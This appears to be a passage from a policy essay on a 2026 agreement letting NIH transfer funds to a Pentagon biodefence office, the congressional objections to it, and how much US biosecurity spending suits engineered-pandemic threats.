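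Around the start of August, Bhattacharya signed an agreement with the Department of Defense. NIH's *Interagency Agreement* (2026) allows NIH to transfer money to the Pentagon office responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence. The office would hire companies and researchers to develop drugs, tests and protective equipment against threats that include pandemic flu and new infectious diseases, but also chemical weapons and radiation. In return for its money, NIH gets a say in the research agenda. It has the final say on what products for civilians must do, while the Pentagon has the final say on products for troops. The agreement also commits NIH to sharing data and new products from its civilian research with the Pentagon office.

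The agreement doesn't specify an amount. Each transfer needs a separate order, and the government didn't release any orders with the agreement. Ars Technica's *NIH to use part of its budget* (2026) cites reporting by Nature that the Pentagon wanted up to a third of NIAID's budget ($2.2 billion a year) and was hearing that it should settle for about 10% ($660 million). Donovan, who works for an advocacy group, notes that the text sets no upper limit and covers all of NIH, not just NIAID. The Pentagon office receives less than $2 billion a year, so even the smaller amount would increase its budget by more than a third.

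Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, made the agreement public on 3 September. In *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds to Cover Department of Defense* (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, 2026), she said Congress had provided the money for research on diseases such as flu, malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. The Pentagon already had its own programmes for medical defences against weapons. DeLauro said it sought the NIH money because the war with Iran had left it short of cash. *House Democrat Says the Pentagon Sought NIH Funds for Defense Use* (Gould, 2026) also described a cash shortage caused by the war.

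Senator Patty Murray, who co-wrote the PREVENT Pandemics Act, also objected. In *Senator Murray on Pentagon Efforts to Rob NIH Funding*, she accused the administration of taking billions from medical research to pad the Pentagon's budget. According to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*, Bhattacharya denied this, saying that NIAID would lead the work and that all of it would fit NIH's public health mission.

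Someone mainly worried about extinction might welcome the transfer, because it could move money from ordinary infections to defences against new ones. The benefit would depend on what the Pentagon buys. A drug that works against many viruses would be valuable in a catastrophic pandemic, but a nerve gas antidote would be useless. Soldiers may need sealed suits for the battlefield, while a country trying to keep its food and power supplies running needs millions of cheap, comfortable masks. Even if NIH had the final say over civilian products, most of the money could still go to military ones.

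Of the cases, this one best shows how money can move to a stronger institution. Congress had decided how much to give each agency, and the agreement would let officials change the balance without another vote. The Pentagon relies on the Economy Act, which lets one agency pay another for goods and services. Donovan argues that the arrangement is unconstitutional because NIH would be paying for the Pentagon's mission instead of buying help with its own. The agreement requires orders to fit NIH's legal powers, so whether Donovan is right may depend on what NIH orders.

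The dispute is much weaker evidence about framing. A war gave the Pentagon a reason to look for money, and Ars Technica notes that NIH had been struggling to award grants fast enough to use its budget, which probably made it an easier target. There is no sign that a franker pitch about engineered pandemics would have protected the money, and such a pitch might have strengthened the Pentagon's claim. Britain's renamed AI Security Institute could face similar pressure, since police and defence agencies have their own uses for security research.

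### How much biosecurity spending suits the worst threats

Shulman and Thornley put American biosecurity spending in 2019 at about $3 billion, a figure they took from a 2018 budget study by Watson and colleagues. They called much of this spending "ill-suited" to the most extreme threats. That opinion is plausible, but they did not estimate the share, name the programmes they had in mind or explain how they judged them.

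The 2026 budget of ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, allows a rough check of the 2019 figure. Its four main accounts happen to add up to a similar sum, but they don't cover the same programmes. For example, they leave out NIAID's research and the Pentagon's own work.

| Account | 2026 budget | Share | Likely use against an unfamiliar engineered virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $1,050 million | 33% | Depends on the product; $10 million is for Disease X |
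| Strategic National Stockpile | $1,000 million | 31% | High for masks, low for drugs against known germs |
| Project BioShield | $850 million | 26% | Mostly low, because it buys products for named threats |
| Pandemic flu | $308 million | 10% | Low for flu vaccines, higher for factories that could switch products |

If only the BioShield and flu accounts count as ill-suited, the share is 36%. If money counts as well-suited only when the budget reserves it for an unknown disease, the ill-suited share is more than 99%. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but to find it an analyst would have to go through the contracts and judge whether each product would still work against a virus nobody had seen before. Most masks would, but most vaccines would not. Smallpox vaccine is hard to classify because it would be extremely valuable if the attacker used smallpox and nearly worthless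 otherwise.

Even a high share wouldn't show that co-benefit framing caused the distortion. The framing explains flu spending fairly well, since factories and research for pandemic flu also help with seasonal flu. It doesn't explain BioShield at all, because the government buys that programme's anthrax and smallpox products out of fear of weapons it already knows about. An advocate who spoke only about biological attack could still end up with a large stockpile of anthrax vaccine.
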